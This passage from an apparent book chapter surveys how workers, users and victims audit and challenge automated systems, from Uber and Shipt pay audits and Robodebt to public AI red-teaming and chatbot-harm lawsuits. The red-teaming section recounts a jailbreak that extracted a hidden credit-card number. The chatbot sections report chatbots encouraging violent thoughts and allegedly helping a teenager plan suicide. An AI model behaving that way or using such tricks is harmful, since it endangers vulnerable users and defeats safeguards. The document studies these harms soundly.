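Warnings about AI also go out of date faster than Green's yearly listings did, because a company can change its model at any time. But this also means that a company that takes one user's report seriously can often fix the fault for everyone who uses its service, whereas a carmaker has to get each owner to bring the car in for repair.

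Publishing a warning can also be riskier with AI. A list of welcoming hotels told travellers where to go and gave hostile readers few new ways to do harm, but a detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards helps people who want to do so. Users who find such a fault may do better to tell the company privately first, but then they depend on the company to respond, and other users stay exposed while they wait.

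The lesson from road safety therefore applies best to chatbots and similar products, whose users can often notice a fault, tell each other about it and switch to another one. It applies less well to risk scores in a hospital or benefits office, where people first need a right to know that the score exists. It hardly applies to an AI system that breaks into a stranger's computer. The victim has no earlier experience with the system to share and no way to avoid it, so protection depends almost entirely on the company that runs the system and on whoever regulates it.

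## Users and workers who test AI systems themselves, 2018–2026

Workers and users have tried to narrow the gap between what they know about AI systems and what companies know by auditing the systems themselves, often with help from researchers. A driver who suspects that an app has cut her pay, for example, has records of only her own trips, while the company has records of everyone's, so app workers pool their pay records. Ordinary users who notice something odd try different inputs and publish what they find. Volunteers at public red-teaming events try to make chatbots produce outputs they are not supposed to.

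### How Shipt's workers checked their pay

Until 2020 Shipt, an American grocery-delivery company owned by the retailer Target, paid workers by a formula that anyone could check:

pay = $5 + 7.5% of the customer's order

That spring it began testing a new system that also took account of mileage and shopping time. Shipt said this would be fairer but kept the formula secret. Workers who thought they were earning less sent screenshots of their past orders to organisers, who typed them into a spreadsheet. This took many hours, so Calacci and Pentland (2022), in *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, worked with the organisers to automate it:

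1. A worker texts her screenshots to a phone number.
2. Software reads the order total, pay, tip and date from each picture.
3. It calculates what the old formula would have paid. If the actual payment differs, it assumes that Shipt used the new system.
4. Once she has sent ten orders, she can ask how the change has affected her.

One worker delivered $187.55 of groceries in September 2020 and received $14.00 before the tip. Under the old formula she would have received $19.07.

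Calacci and Pentland had 5,271 orders from 140 workers after removing misread orders and anyone who had sent fewer than ten orders. Workers earned an average of $0.57 more per order under the new system, but 41 per cent of them earned less, and half of those lost at least a tenth of their order pay. The losses continued week after week, so they were not just bad luck.

Any of these workers could have compared her own orders with the old formula on paper, but that would not have shown her that two in five workers were losing money while the average rose. According to Noor's *Shipt's 'Effort-Based' Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows*, the company replied that average base pay had stayed consistent. Average pay can stay consistent even when many people lose a lot of money.

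Some workers went on strike in October 2020, but Shipt still extended the system to its whole workforce, which VICE's *Target’s Delivery App Workers to Be Paid by a Blackbox Algorithm Nationwide* put at 200,000. Gizmodo reported that in newer data the share of workers losing money had risen from 41 to 60 per cent. The researchers speculated that Shipt was lowering pay, but the publicity may instead have attracted more workers with a grievance. The volunteers were recruited through organisers and online forums, not at random, so even the original 41 per cent may not hold for all 200,000.

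### What Uber keeps from each fare

In Britain and the European Union, people can demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit for app workers, makes these requests on behalf of Uber drivers. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) combined the records of 258 British drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

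They wanted to know what had happened since February 2023, when Uber began introducing "dynamic pricing" in Britain. Before then, Uber took a fixed 25 per cent of each fare. Under the new system, it set the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for every trip. Drivers could no longer see the fare, and Uber barred them from asking passengers about it.

Each driver's data came in 40 or more files, with no trip number to connect fares with payments, so the researchers matched them by time. Fifteen drivers helped decide what to measure. Uber counts a driver as working only from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger, but a British employment tribunal also counted the time spent waiting for a job. On a graph that showed both measures, drivers called the line based on the tribunal's definition "the real line".

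| Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Not counting waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Most of the fall is invisible under Uber's definition because it came from longer unpaid waits. These figures are before fuel, insurance and repairs.

Uber had said that its cut was stable on average. In the records, the mean did stay at 25 per cent, but the median rose to 29. This can happen if the company takes more on most trips and loses money on a few. Uber also took a larger share of expensive fares. Of the 114 drivers with records from both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change.

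Binns and colleagues do not claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Passenger demand and the number of drivers changed at the same time, and drivers who sign up with a campaign group may have had more trouble with Uber than most of its 100,000 or so drivers in Britain. In late 2024, before the study came out, Uber began showing drivers its average weekly cut, though not its cut from each trip. Worker Info Exchange has since sued Uber over its pay system on behalf of drivers in seven countries, as TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* reports.

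Records can also help a driver whose account the company has closed. Worker Info Exchange challenged one closure by comparing location data from the driver's phone with Uber's log of activity on the device. In 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for suspending or removing drivers with no human involved in the decision. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the case followed a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

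### When the records contradict the drivers

American drivers have no general right to their data, so a union in Colorado tried another way to get it. Researchers first suggested a code that passengers could scan to report their fare. Drivers rejected this because a passenger might complain and Uber might then close the driver's account. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025, *FairFare*) instead built a website where drivers could share their Uber history through an outside payroll-data service. The union recruited 45 drivers, whose records covered 76,625 rides.

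Before seeing their results, drivers guessed that Uber's average cut was 55 per cent. The true figure was 33, which was still more than the 21 per cent they thought would be fair. Drivers probably remember the worst trips best. One British driver described earning £32 from a trip for which the passenger had paid £64. Such trips occur, but they are not typical in the pooled records.

Even the 33 per cent average may be slightly too high, because the researchers left out rides on which Uber lost money.

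In June 2024 Colorado passed a law that requires ride-hailing companies to show drivers and passengers both the fare and the driver's pay after each trip. Two union officials said data from Calacci and colleagues had helped them negotiate and had influenced the law's wording. The team could not trace any phrase in the law to its data, and it acknowledges that the officials may have been reluctant to criticise researchers they hoped to keep working with. The officials found averages less useful than extreme cases, such as rides on which Uber kept 80 per cent or more of the fare. Although campaigns have good reason to publicise such cases, legislators need to know how common they are.

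Such projects are hard to sustain. When Calacci and Pentland published their study, no workers' group had taken over the Shipt tool without researchers' help. Driver's Seat, a cooperative that let app workers pool their data, had ten members and was struggling to find funding, according to its entry in the Platform Co-op Directory (2024).

### Pay pressure and danger on the road

Delivery riders paid per order through an app have a financial reason to speed, like Kenya's matatu drivers. A British study compared motorcyclists who delivered hot food through apps with those employed directly by restaurants. The figures below come from ETSC's *Road collisions more likely for takeaway riders in the gig economy* (2022) and *Road collisions more likely for takeaway delivery riders* (2022).

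| What riders reported | App riders | Employed riders |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure makes them more likely to speed | 56% | 39% |
| Time pressure makes them more likely to run red lights | 21% | 12% |
| Their phone distracts them | 57% | 21% |
| A collision damaged their vehicle | 25% | 7% |
| A collision injured them or someone else | 11% | 6% |

App riders may also spend more hours on the road, which would give them more collisions regardless of how they rode. But they are probably more distracted by their phones because they use them to accept jobs. Heriot-Watt University reports that couriers on per-delivery pay were also more likely than those on hourly pay to say they had altered electric bikes to go faster.

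In posts that *From algorithmic efficiency to cascading health burdens* analysed, many Chinese riders said they would stop breaking traffic rules if they had enough time for each delivery. Some of this may be excuse-making, as with the fatalistic drivers in Côte d'Ivoire, but the deadlines are real. *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China* notes that riders often have to make up the time when a restaurant is late with the food.

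Paying more for each delivery may not relieve the pressure. An, Garin and Kovak (2025), in *Delivering Higher Pay?*, studied a minimum rate per task for delivery drivers and found that drivers then spent more unpaid time waiting between jobs. They attribute this to better pay attracting more drivers, until each gets so few jobs that expected earnings return to the old level. Paying for waiting time might work better, but a regulator trying this would need records like those Worker Info Exchange collected. None of the three pay audits recorded crashes, so they cannot establish whether a particular pay system injures people. Finding out would require matching pay records with insurance claims, which Habyarimana and Jack used to test their stickers.

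### Ordinary users who notice a fault

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) gave its name to an existing practice in which users notice harmful behaviour in a system, try to understand it and investigate further, whether or not they know how the system works.

In a well-known example, Twitter users tested the software that had cropped the site's photo previews since 2018. The software predicted which part of a photograph people would look at first and cropped the preview around it. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white user, posted pictures of a video call with a Black colleague and noticed that the preview showed only Madland. Other users then ran their own tests with tall images that had a photograph of Barack Obama at one end and one of the white senator Mitch McConnell at the other. The preview kept showing McConnell, even when they swapped the two photographs or changed the colour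 of the men's ties.

Twitter said it had tested its photo-cropping software before launch and found no racial or gender bias. Three of its researchers, Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra, then tested it on many pairs of photographs. They found a 4 per cent difference from equal treatment in favour of white people over Black people, and an 8 per cent difference in favour of women over men. Twitter began showing whole photographs on phones in 2021 and concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures.

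Users had therefore found a bias that the company's own test had missed, but it was much smaller than anyone who had seen only the Obama pictures would have expected. People share striking results and rarely post tests in which nothing happened, so their posts can help uncover a fault but are a poor basis for estimating its size.

The photo software was also unusually easy to audit because every user could see the output, repeat someone else's test within a minute and post the result where the company would notice it.

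In 2022, Michelle Lam and colleagues tested whether software could make audits by users more systematic. Seventeen people without technical training each rated a small set of online comments for toxicity. The software used these ratings to predict how each person would judge many more comments, then showed where a widely used toxicity filter disagreed with those predictions. Participants rediscovered problems that experts had reported and found others that experts had mostly overlooked, such as veiled hatred that the filter let through and reclaimed slurs that it wrongly flagged.

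*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) also cites research on how users find harmful behaviour that expert-led audits miss. Most of the evidence comes from successful audits, so it does not show how often users raise false alarms or what they miss. In a fairer comparison, users and professional testers would test the same system for the same number of hours, and independent judges would check every fault that either group reported.

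### Public red teaming

In August 2023, 2,244 people queued at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, to attack AI models from eight companies. Each had 50 minutes at a laptop and a choice of 21 challenges, such as getting a model to produce political misinformation or reveal a hidden credit-card number. A student solved the credit-card challenge by telling the model that his name was the number on file and then asking it what his name was. Over two and a half days, participants held more than 17,000 conversations with the models.

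These totals measure how much testing people did, not how many faults companies fixed. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company later changed a model because of DEF CON or because its own staff had found the same fault. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), which reviewed six red-teaming exercises including the one at DEF CON, notes that industry teams do not disclose all their methods.

The 2024 event had a clearer process for turning complaints into changes. Its 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and had to show that it behaved differently from what its documentation led users to expect. A panel from the institute judged their reports, paid for the successful ones and decided how to change the documentation. Correcting the documentation warns users about a fault but does not fix the model. The process resembled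 Victor Green's appeal for readers' corrections, except that here the product's maker responded to the reports.

That autumn, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the non-profit Humane Intelligence opened an online round of testing to US residents, then held a two-day event in Virginia. The institute had not published the results when Wired reported in 2025 that participants had found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, and that some risk categories in the government's testing guidance were too vague to use.

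Singapore asked a question that most testing had neglected. IMDA (2025), the government agency that ran its 2024 challenge with Humane Intelligence, said that AI testing did not adequately cover non-Western contexts. Participants looked for stereotypes in four models, working in English and in regional languages. Campaign Asia gives these figures:

| Round | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 54 people from nine countries | 1,335 successful attempts |
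| Online | More than 300 people from seven countries | 1,887 confirmed out of 3,104 submitted |

A single prompt was enough to produce 86.1 per cent of the cases of bias, so people could run into these stereotypes in everyday use without trying to trick the model. The in-person group knew the languages and cultures well, which a laboratory's own testers might not. But they were specialists in linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, so their success is weak evidence of what untrained members of the public can find. In the online round, reviewers did not confirm about two in five submissions, and the totals would be much less reliable if nobody had checked them.

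The challenge did not measure how many of these stereotypes the developers already knew about. The number of successful attempts is also not a rate of bias, because participants were deliberately looking for bias. Developers could rerun the successful prompts to check whether later models are better. The 2026 challenge instead tested whether AI apps leak private data. It had more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026).

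### Unpaid testers and company control

Autonomous-car companies pay professional test drivers, but volunteers did much of the testing described here. The Twitter users who exposed the cropping bias were unpaid, though in 2021 Twitter offered prizes for finding further bias in the same software. The winner received $3,500 for showing that the software favoured slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces. In return for their screenshots, Shipt's workers got a summary of their own pay, which the designers described as a kind of compensation. Calacci and colleagues warn that app workers are already weary of researchers, and asking them to supply more data for free adds to the work of people who are often short of money.

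Volunteers can also test only the systems and data they can access. At DEF CON in 2023, the organisers set the challenges, so participants could not examine how a hospital or benefits office was using the same models. FairFare covered Uber but not Lyft because Lyft's data did not include the passenger's fare. In Britain, a field in Uber's records stopped showing the fare in February 2022, so Binns and colleagues could not calculate the company's cut for the year just before dynamic pricing began. Uber made the change while altering its payment arrangements after a court ruling, so it may not have been trying to hide anything.

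Findings are also harder to use when it is unclear which version of a model they describe. Campaign Asia reports that the Singapore challenge tested a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while a participants' report from the University of Tokyo (2024) lists one with 1 billion. A fault in the smaller model might not exist in the larger one.

Binns and colleagues tried to measure how quickly drivers' knowledge goes out of date. They trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in another. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that. The model scored 0.84 when it used trips from 2021 to predict pay in 2022, but −54 when it used trips from 2022 to predict pay in 2023. The researchers take this drop as a sign that dynamic pricing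 had made drivers' experience much less useful. A year later the score was back up to 0.89, so drivers could perhaps relearn the system if Uber stopped changing it.

Their own table casts some doubt on this reading. Trips from 2017 predicted pay in 2023 fairly well, with a score of 0.79, and trips from 2019 predicted pay in 2024 even better. If dynamic pricing had made old experience worthless, these scores should have been poor too. The 2022 change in Uber's records may explain part of the collapse, but the researchers would need Uber's help to find out.

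## People harmed by AI systems who demand an answer, 2016–2026

Uber drivers who had pooled their records still needed a court, a regulator or a legislature to make the company change anything. People who have lost money, their health or a relative to an automated system also need these institutions to force a change. Like the parents in Mothers Against Drunk Driving, some have organised to get an explanation, compensation or a change in the law.

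The best-documented case is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and demanded money from welfare recipients who often owed nothing. It relied on arithmetic that anyone could repeat with a calculator and did not use machine learning. It is still relevant to AI because people have to contest a government computer's wrong decision in much the same way however the computer reached it, though most errors in AI systems would be harder to explain.

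### How Robodebt created false debts

Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the government's benefits office. The tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. The Robodebt scheme divided each total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the two differed, the person had to explain why, and if they didn't or couldn't, the averaged figure became the basis for a debt.

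Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and goes on benefits for the other half. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year:

13,000 ÷ 26 = 500

The system counts her as earning A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported no income. She therefore appears to have hidden A$6,500 and has to prove that she didn't, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

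The law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, so the government could not lawfully claim a debt based only on their average earnings. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

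### The warnings that ministers ignored

Government lawyers had pointed out the problem before the scheme began. According to *Justice for Robodebt* (Greggery, 2023), the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, was told in a February 2015 briefing that the plan needed a change in the law. Within a week of his signing the briefing, officials had drafted a proposal saying that no change was necessary. Greggery, a barrister who assisted the later public inquiry, writes that no official clearly explained the reversal.

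As the scheme grew in late 2016, people began comparing their debt letters on Twitter under #NotMyDebt. Lyndsey Jackson, a digital strategist, set up a website of the same name over the New Year weekend. She told RealKM (*Giving language to the people*, 2019) that she had hoped for about 20 stories. More than 300 arrived in the first month or so, and the site had 1,231 by November 2019. Volunteers looked for people complaining on Facebook and Twitter and asked them to tell their stories on the site. One contributor had phoned Centrelink five times about a spreadsheet that was supposed to explain the debt. Three of the staff could not explain it, a fourth had never heard of it, and the fifth left the caller more confused.

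The site also told people how to appeal and explained the calculation in plain language. Jackson recalled that early television reports struggled to describe what was wrong, and that the volunteers also took a while to describe it.

The stories came from less than 0.3 per cent of the people affected, and they were not a random sample. This mattered less here because the government used the same averaging method on everyone, so if it was unlawful for one person, it was unlawful for all of them. Such a sample would have been a serious weakness if the aim had been to measure average losses, as it was for Shipt's workers. The stories also helped people realise that their own debt was not an isolated mistake.

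For almost three years, however, these efforts did not stop the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, told the government early on that it doubted the scheme was lawful and raised the issue in the media, but saw no changes that addressed its concerns. According to The Conversation, when a few people spoke publicly about their debts, the department released private information about them. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, accuses earlier ministers of dismissing or ignoring victims and community groups for almost five years. It came from a rival party, but Greggery also writes that those responsible had "deflected, rebuffed or completely ignored" enormous efforts by many people.

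Two official bodies could question the government, but neither stopped it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an inquiry in January 2017, and a senior official misled it. A tribunal that hears appeals against benefit decisions rejected income averaging many times, but it did not publish its first-level rulings. A successful appeal could therefore cancel one person's debt without the next person learning which argument had worked.

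### What the courts and the Royal Commission added

Victoria Legal Aid took the government to court. The department cancelled the first claimant's debt after she sued, which threatened to end the case before a judge could rule on the practice of raising debts from averages alone. The government conceded a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, in November 2019. That month the private law firm Gordon Legal started a class action for everyone affected, and the government stopped the practice.

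In the class action, the government admitted that these debts had no proper legal basis. It promised to cancel or refund them and to pay another A$112 million. The judge who approved the settlement in 2021 called the scheme a "shameful chapter" and said ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. But he saw little evidence that they had known it was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy.

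Labor won the 2022 election after promising a Royal Commission, an inquiry that can compel people to give evidence and hand over documents. The Commission called more than 100 witnesses and obtained over 900,000 documents. The claimants' lawyers had not seen many of these documents in 2021, as Justice Beach explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The new evidence allowed them to allege misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official knew an act was unlawful and likely to hurt someone, or was recklessly indifferent to both.

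Two members of the class action tried to reopen the settlement on this basis. Before a court had decided whether misfeasance had occurred, the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more. Beach approved the deal in June 2026. Of the total, A$475 million is for compensation and the rest is for legal and administrative costs.

The 2021 settlement paid each recipient an average of about A$260 after legal fees. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people registered for the new settlement. If they all qualify and all the money is paid out, they will receive about A$3,500 each on average, after a A$35 million commission to the company that helped fund the litigation. Most of those who repaid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without proving any loss, or submit evidence and ask for more. People whose close relative died partly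 because of a Robodebt can claim for psychiatric illness.

Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, says the fixed payments should arrive between that month and March 2027. Payments based on individual evidence will not start until mid-2028, more than ten years after many people received their first letter.

The New Daily (2025) puts the government's total liability for Robodebt at nearly A$2.43 billion. This seems to include all A$1.763 billion of cancelled debts, about A$1 billion of which the government never collected. The refunds and the two settlements come to about A$1.41 billion, which is a better measure of the cash cost.

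The individuals who ran the scheme have faced much lighter consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026, NACC found that two of them, both public servants, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials in another department while they were preparing a cabinet submission in 2015, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, by then a former prime minister. The findings came with no referral for criminal prosecution, and ACOSS (2026), a national welfare council, said they would be devastating to victims. Centrelink had taken A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning. She called the decision "grossly disappointing" in Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

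Holding the whole organisation responsible, as Bovens suggests, helped claimants here because they did not have to identify who had designed the calculation. But when the organisation is a government, taxpayers, including the people it wronged, bear the cost.

### How much the campaign contributed

The Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called mainstream reporting of the Robodebt scandal "patchy" and praised people on Twitter for a "remarkably useful and important public service". Researchers who had followed the hashtags since 2016 argue in The Conversation that a small group of activists kept up much of the pressure that led to the Royal Commission. About 100 accounts wrote roughly half of the early posts. The activists also coined the name "Robodebt", which the government later used for the inquiry.

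Tweet counts cannot show how much this influenced the decision to hold an inquiry. Labor politicians and their supporters joined the campaign in large numbers after their party lost the 2019 election, and they had their own reasons to embarrass the government. The court cases depended on a legal argument that needed only one suitable claimant. The most plausible view is that the volunteers kept public attention on the issue and made it understandable, but that the scheme ended because lawyers took it to court.

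The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) tried to make later warnings harder to ignore. In its 57 recommendations, it asked the government to consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to audit automated decisions. It also wanted people to have a clear way to seek review and experts to be able to inspect the algorithms. It recommended that tribunals publish important first-level rulings on benefits, so that one person's successful appeal could help others.

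### San José's cameras

Robodebt's victims could object only after the letters arrived, whereas residents of San José, California, could comment while the city was still testing its system.

In July 2023 the city council asked staff whether software could help enforce a 72-hour limit on street parking. The city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle that drove around one district, and companies used the pictures to train software to recognise objects. Young and Kneese (2025) explain in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that the objects included potholes, blocked bicycle lanes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people might be living in.

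The city's digital privacy office worked with AIMLab, part of the research institute Data & Society, on a community-based impact assessment, a study of who a system might harm, done before its owner decides whether to use it more widely. Community organisations took part, and many of the residents who raised concerns worked for immigrant rights. The city directly contacted groups representing homeless people.

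Participants feared that the city would use the software to punish people living in vehicles rather than help them find housing. They wanted to know whether its purpose was enforcement, public safety or access to services. They also asked whether the city was doing enough about high rents, which had forced some people into their vehicles. An accuracy test would not have raised the question of the software's purpose, since even software that correctly identifies every occupied van can help the city tow people's homes.

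While the assessment was under way, The Guardian ran a front-page story calling the pilot the first of its kind in the country. After a fierce public response, city staff said they would reassess the project. The city then dropped its plans to detect tents, lived-in vehicles and "vehicle blight" and focused on road safety instead.

Young and Kneese acknowledge that the article did more than their assessment to prompt the city to act. This is fairly strong evidence, because researchers who run impact assessments have an incentive to make them look effective. The assessment still seems to have influenced what the city did next, since residents had named road safety as a priority during it. Without the article, the city might have made the same change later or not at all, and one case is not enough to tell which.

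In Bovens's terms, the assessment was closer to consultation than to accountability. City staff listened to residents' questions, but residents could not impose any consequence if the answers were poor. The newspaper's readers could at least threaten officials with embarrassment. Even then, the city changed the project voluntarily and could later reverse the decision.

City staff told the researchers that making the assessment public from the start could have addressed some of the article's concerns. Young and Kneese also suggest working with journalists, but they admit that this is a more adversarial approach and that assessors often need the owner's cooperation to see the system at all. A city may not give them access if it expects press coverage of its pilot.

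In Austin, Texas, a larger exercise involved about 409 residents in five meetings between 2025 and 2026. The organisers write in Just Tech that the resulting briefs directly informed recommendations for the city's AI policy, but they do not name a system that the city changed or stopped as a result. They also warn that communities can report a harm clearly and still be ignored if institutions do not believe them.

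### Support groups for people harmed by chatbots

Long conversations with chatbots have left some users with delusions, such as the belief that they had made a world-changing discovery. People in these groups often call such an episode a "spiral". The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation founded in the summer of 2025, supports affected users and their families. According to Futurism, Etienne Brisson started it after a spiral with ChatGPT put someone he loved in hospital for weeks under a court order.

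The support group's first members found one another online. A software developer who had seen a woman's delusions damage her family searched the web for words that seemed typical of such delusions, and found hundreds of pages and posts by people apparently in similar crises. Others joined through Reddit or the project's online form. By January 2026 the group had about 200 members, including relatives of people who had been hospitalised, disappeared or died (Michigan Public, 2026). One moderator, Allan Brooks, had been through a delusional spiral himself. The moderators say the group cannot replace professional therapy.

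The group is a clear example of community-based safety. Members help one another recover and try to get people out of a spiral while it is still happening, which a court case would be too slow to do.

The group has also helped researchers obtain evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations from 19 users who reported psychological harm, many of them from a support group. Futurism reports that when users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged them 16.7 per cent of the time and encouraged or assisted them 33.3 per cent of the time, and that the chatbots discouraged thoughts of self-harm about 56 per cent of the time.

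These percentages come from conversations that had gone badly wrong, so we cannot use them to judge how chatbots respond to most people in distress. We also cannot conclude from the logs that a chatbot caused anyone's illness. Someone who is already becoming unwell may spend more hours talking to a chatbot, whose replies may then make the illness worse. But the logs record what the chatbots wrote, so the companies cannot dismiss the whole problem as faulty memory.

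Only the companies have the records to estimate how common such conversations are. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The estimates include people who showed these signs whether or not ChatGPT had contributed to their distress.

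### What bereaved parents alleged and what followed

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, and Google, which had close ties to the company. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell, had died by suicide that February. She alleged that the app had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship with a chatbot and had failed to protect him. The companies denied responsibility.

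In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including product-liability claims about the app's design. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as speech protected by the US Constitution. As courts do at this stage, the judge assumed that Garcia's allegations were true to decide whether they would justify a claim, and did not find that the chatbot had caused Sewell's death. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, so those cases produced no such finding.

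Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They found his conversations with ChatGPT after he died, and allege that it discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both descriptions of the conversations could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and give harmful advice in another.

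Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed that November. Four concerned suicides and three concerned delusions or other psychological harm, including one brought by Brooks.

Three parents (Garcia, Matthew Raine and a mother from Texas) also testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025. That month, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they tested and monitored chatbots that act as companions. The companies had to answer, but the orders did not themselves penalise them for past harm.

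California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, with Garcia's support. Since January 2026, operators have had to maintain a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that it's time to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 in damages for each one. Some child-safety groups had withdrawn their support for the bill because they thought amendments had weakened it. The governor vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed this one.

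The companies changed their products too. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued and introduced them in late September 2025. That November, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It cited news reports and questions from regulators in its announcement, which is unusually direct evidence of what prompted the change. The new limits may not work, since teenagers can lie about their age or use another app.

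### Where people can complain

People without a lawyer or a newspaper behind them have several formal routes, but most cannot force a company to compensate them.

| Route | Who can use it | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint under the EU AI Act | Anyone with reason to think that someone has broken the Act | The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but it need not order a remedy for the person who complained |
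| Complaint under EU data-protection law | Anyone who thinks their personal data has been misused | The authority must handle the complaint and can order changes or impose a fine; the person can go to court if it fails to respond |
| Public incident database | Anyone | Nothing |
| Lawsuit under California's chatbot law | People injured by a violation | A court can order damages or a change in conduct |

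The EU AI Act also provides a right to an explanation. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, people significantly affected by certain decisions made using those systems, such as a refusal of benefits, will be able to ask whoever used the system what role it played. An explanation could help someone discover that a system was involved and appeal, though it does not reverse the decision.

Data-protection complaints are currently backed by stronger powers. One such complaint led to the Dutch fine on Uber, though drivers waited about six years for the fine.

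The best-known public database is the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that has collected reports of harm since 2020. Anyone can submit a case, and editors check it before adding it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, runs another database that gathers incidents from the news. These databases can help researchers and journalists notice that separate cases have a common cause, as the stories on the #NotMyDebt site did. But they rely heavily on press reports, so they are likely to miss people who never find out that a system harmed them. The companies named in them also have no duty to reply.

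American car owners have a better route through NHTSA, which can also act on complaints about robotaxis. The United States has no equivalent federal safety regulator for chatbots.

### What turned testimony into consequences

| Case | Who could demand an answer | What they concluded | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Robodebt complaints | Ombudsman and tribunal | Tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging | Scheme continued |
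| Robodebt in court, 2019–2021 | Federal Court | Government had no legal basis for the debts, as it admitted | Refunds and A$112 million |
| Robodebt after the inquiry, 2022–2026 | Royal Commission, Federal Court and NACC | Two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct | Up to A$548.5 million more, but no referral for prosecution |
| San José's cameras | Residents' groups informally, then the press | Residents feared punishment of homeless people | City dropped the most contested uses |
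| Chatbot families | Courts, legislators and regulators | A judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed | Settlements, a state law and limits on teenagers' use |

The number of people harmed mattered less than one might expect. Robodebt wronged hundreds of thousands of people and continued for more than four years, whereas a few families suing over their children's deaths contributed to a new law and changes to two major products within about a year. The number did matter for the Robodebt class action, which was worth bringing because many small losses added up to a large claim.

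Legal power made the clearest difference. The government could disregard 1,231 stories on a website but not a claim in the Federal Court. Most of the money in these cases came from a court order or from a settlement that avoided a trial. San José changed course without either, probably because the pilot was small and officials could easily drop part of it. A government that expects to recover more than a billion dollars, or a company whose main product is at stake, has much more reason to resist bad publicity.

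Documents may have mattered almost as much. Robodebt allows a rough before-and-after comparison, because largely the same victims sued the same government twice over the same scheme. The government paid A$112 million before the inquiry's documents came out and agreed to pay nearly five times as much afterwards. The documents probably do not explain the whole increase, since Labor had come to power in the meantime and had less reason to defend a scheme its opponents had created. The chatbot families had an advantage because they could often read the conversations on a relative's device before they sued, but they would still need a court's help to find out what the company had known about the risk.

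All this litigation also depended on someone willing to pay for it. Gordon Legal took on the original Robodebt class action on a no-win, no-fee basis, and in 2021 the judge doubted that anyone could have brought the case otherwise. A firm can take that risk when a large payment is possible. The San José residents who objected to the cameras had lost no money they could sue for, so they would have found it much harder to find a lawyer on the same terms.

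## Self-driving cars on public streets, 2018–2026

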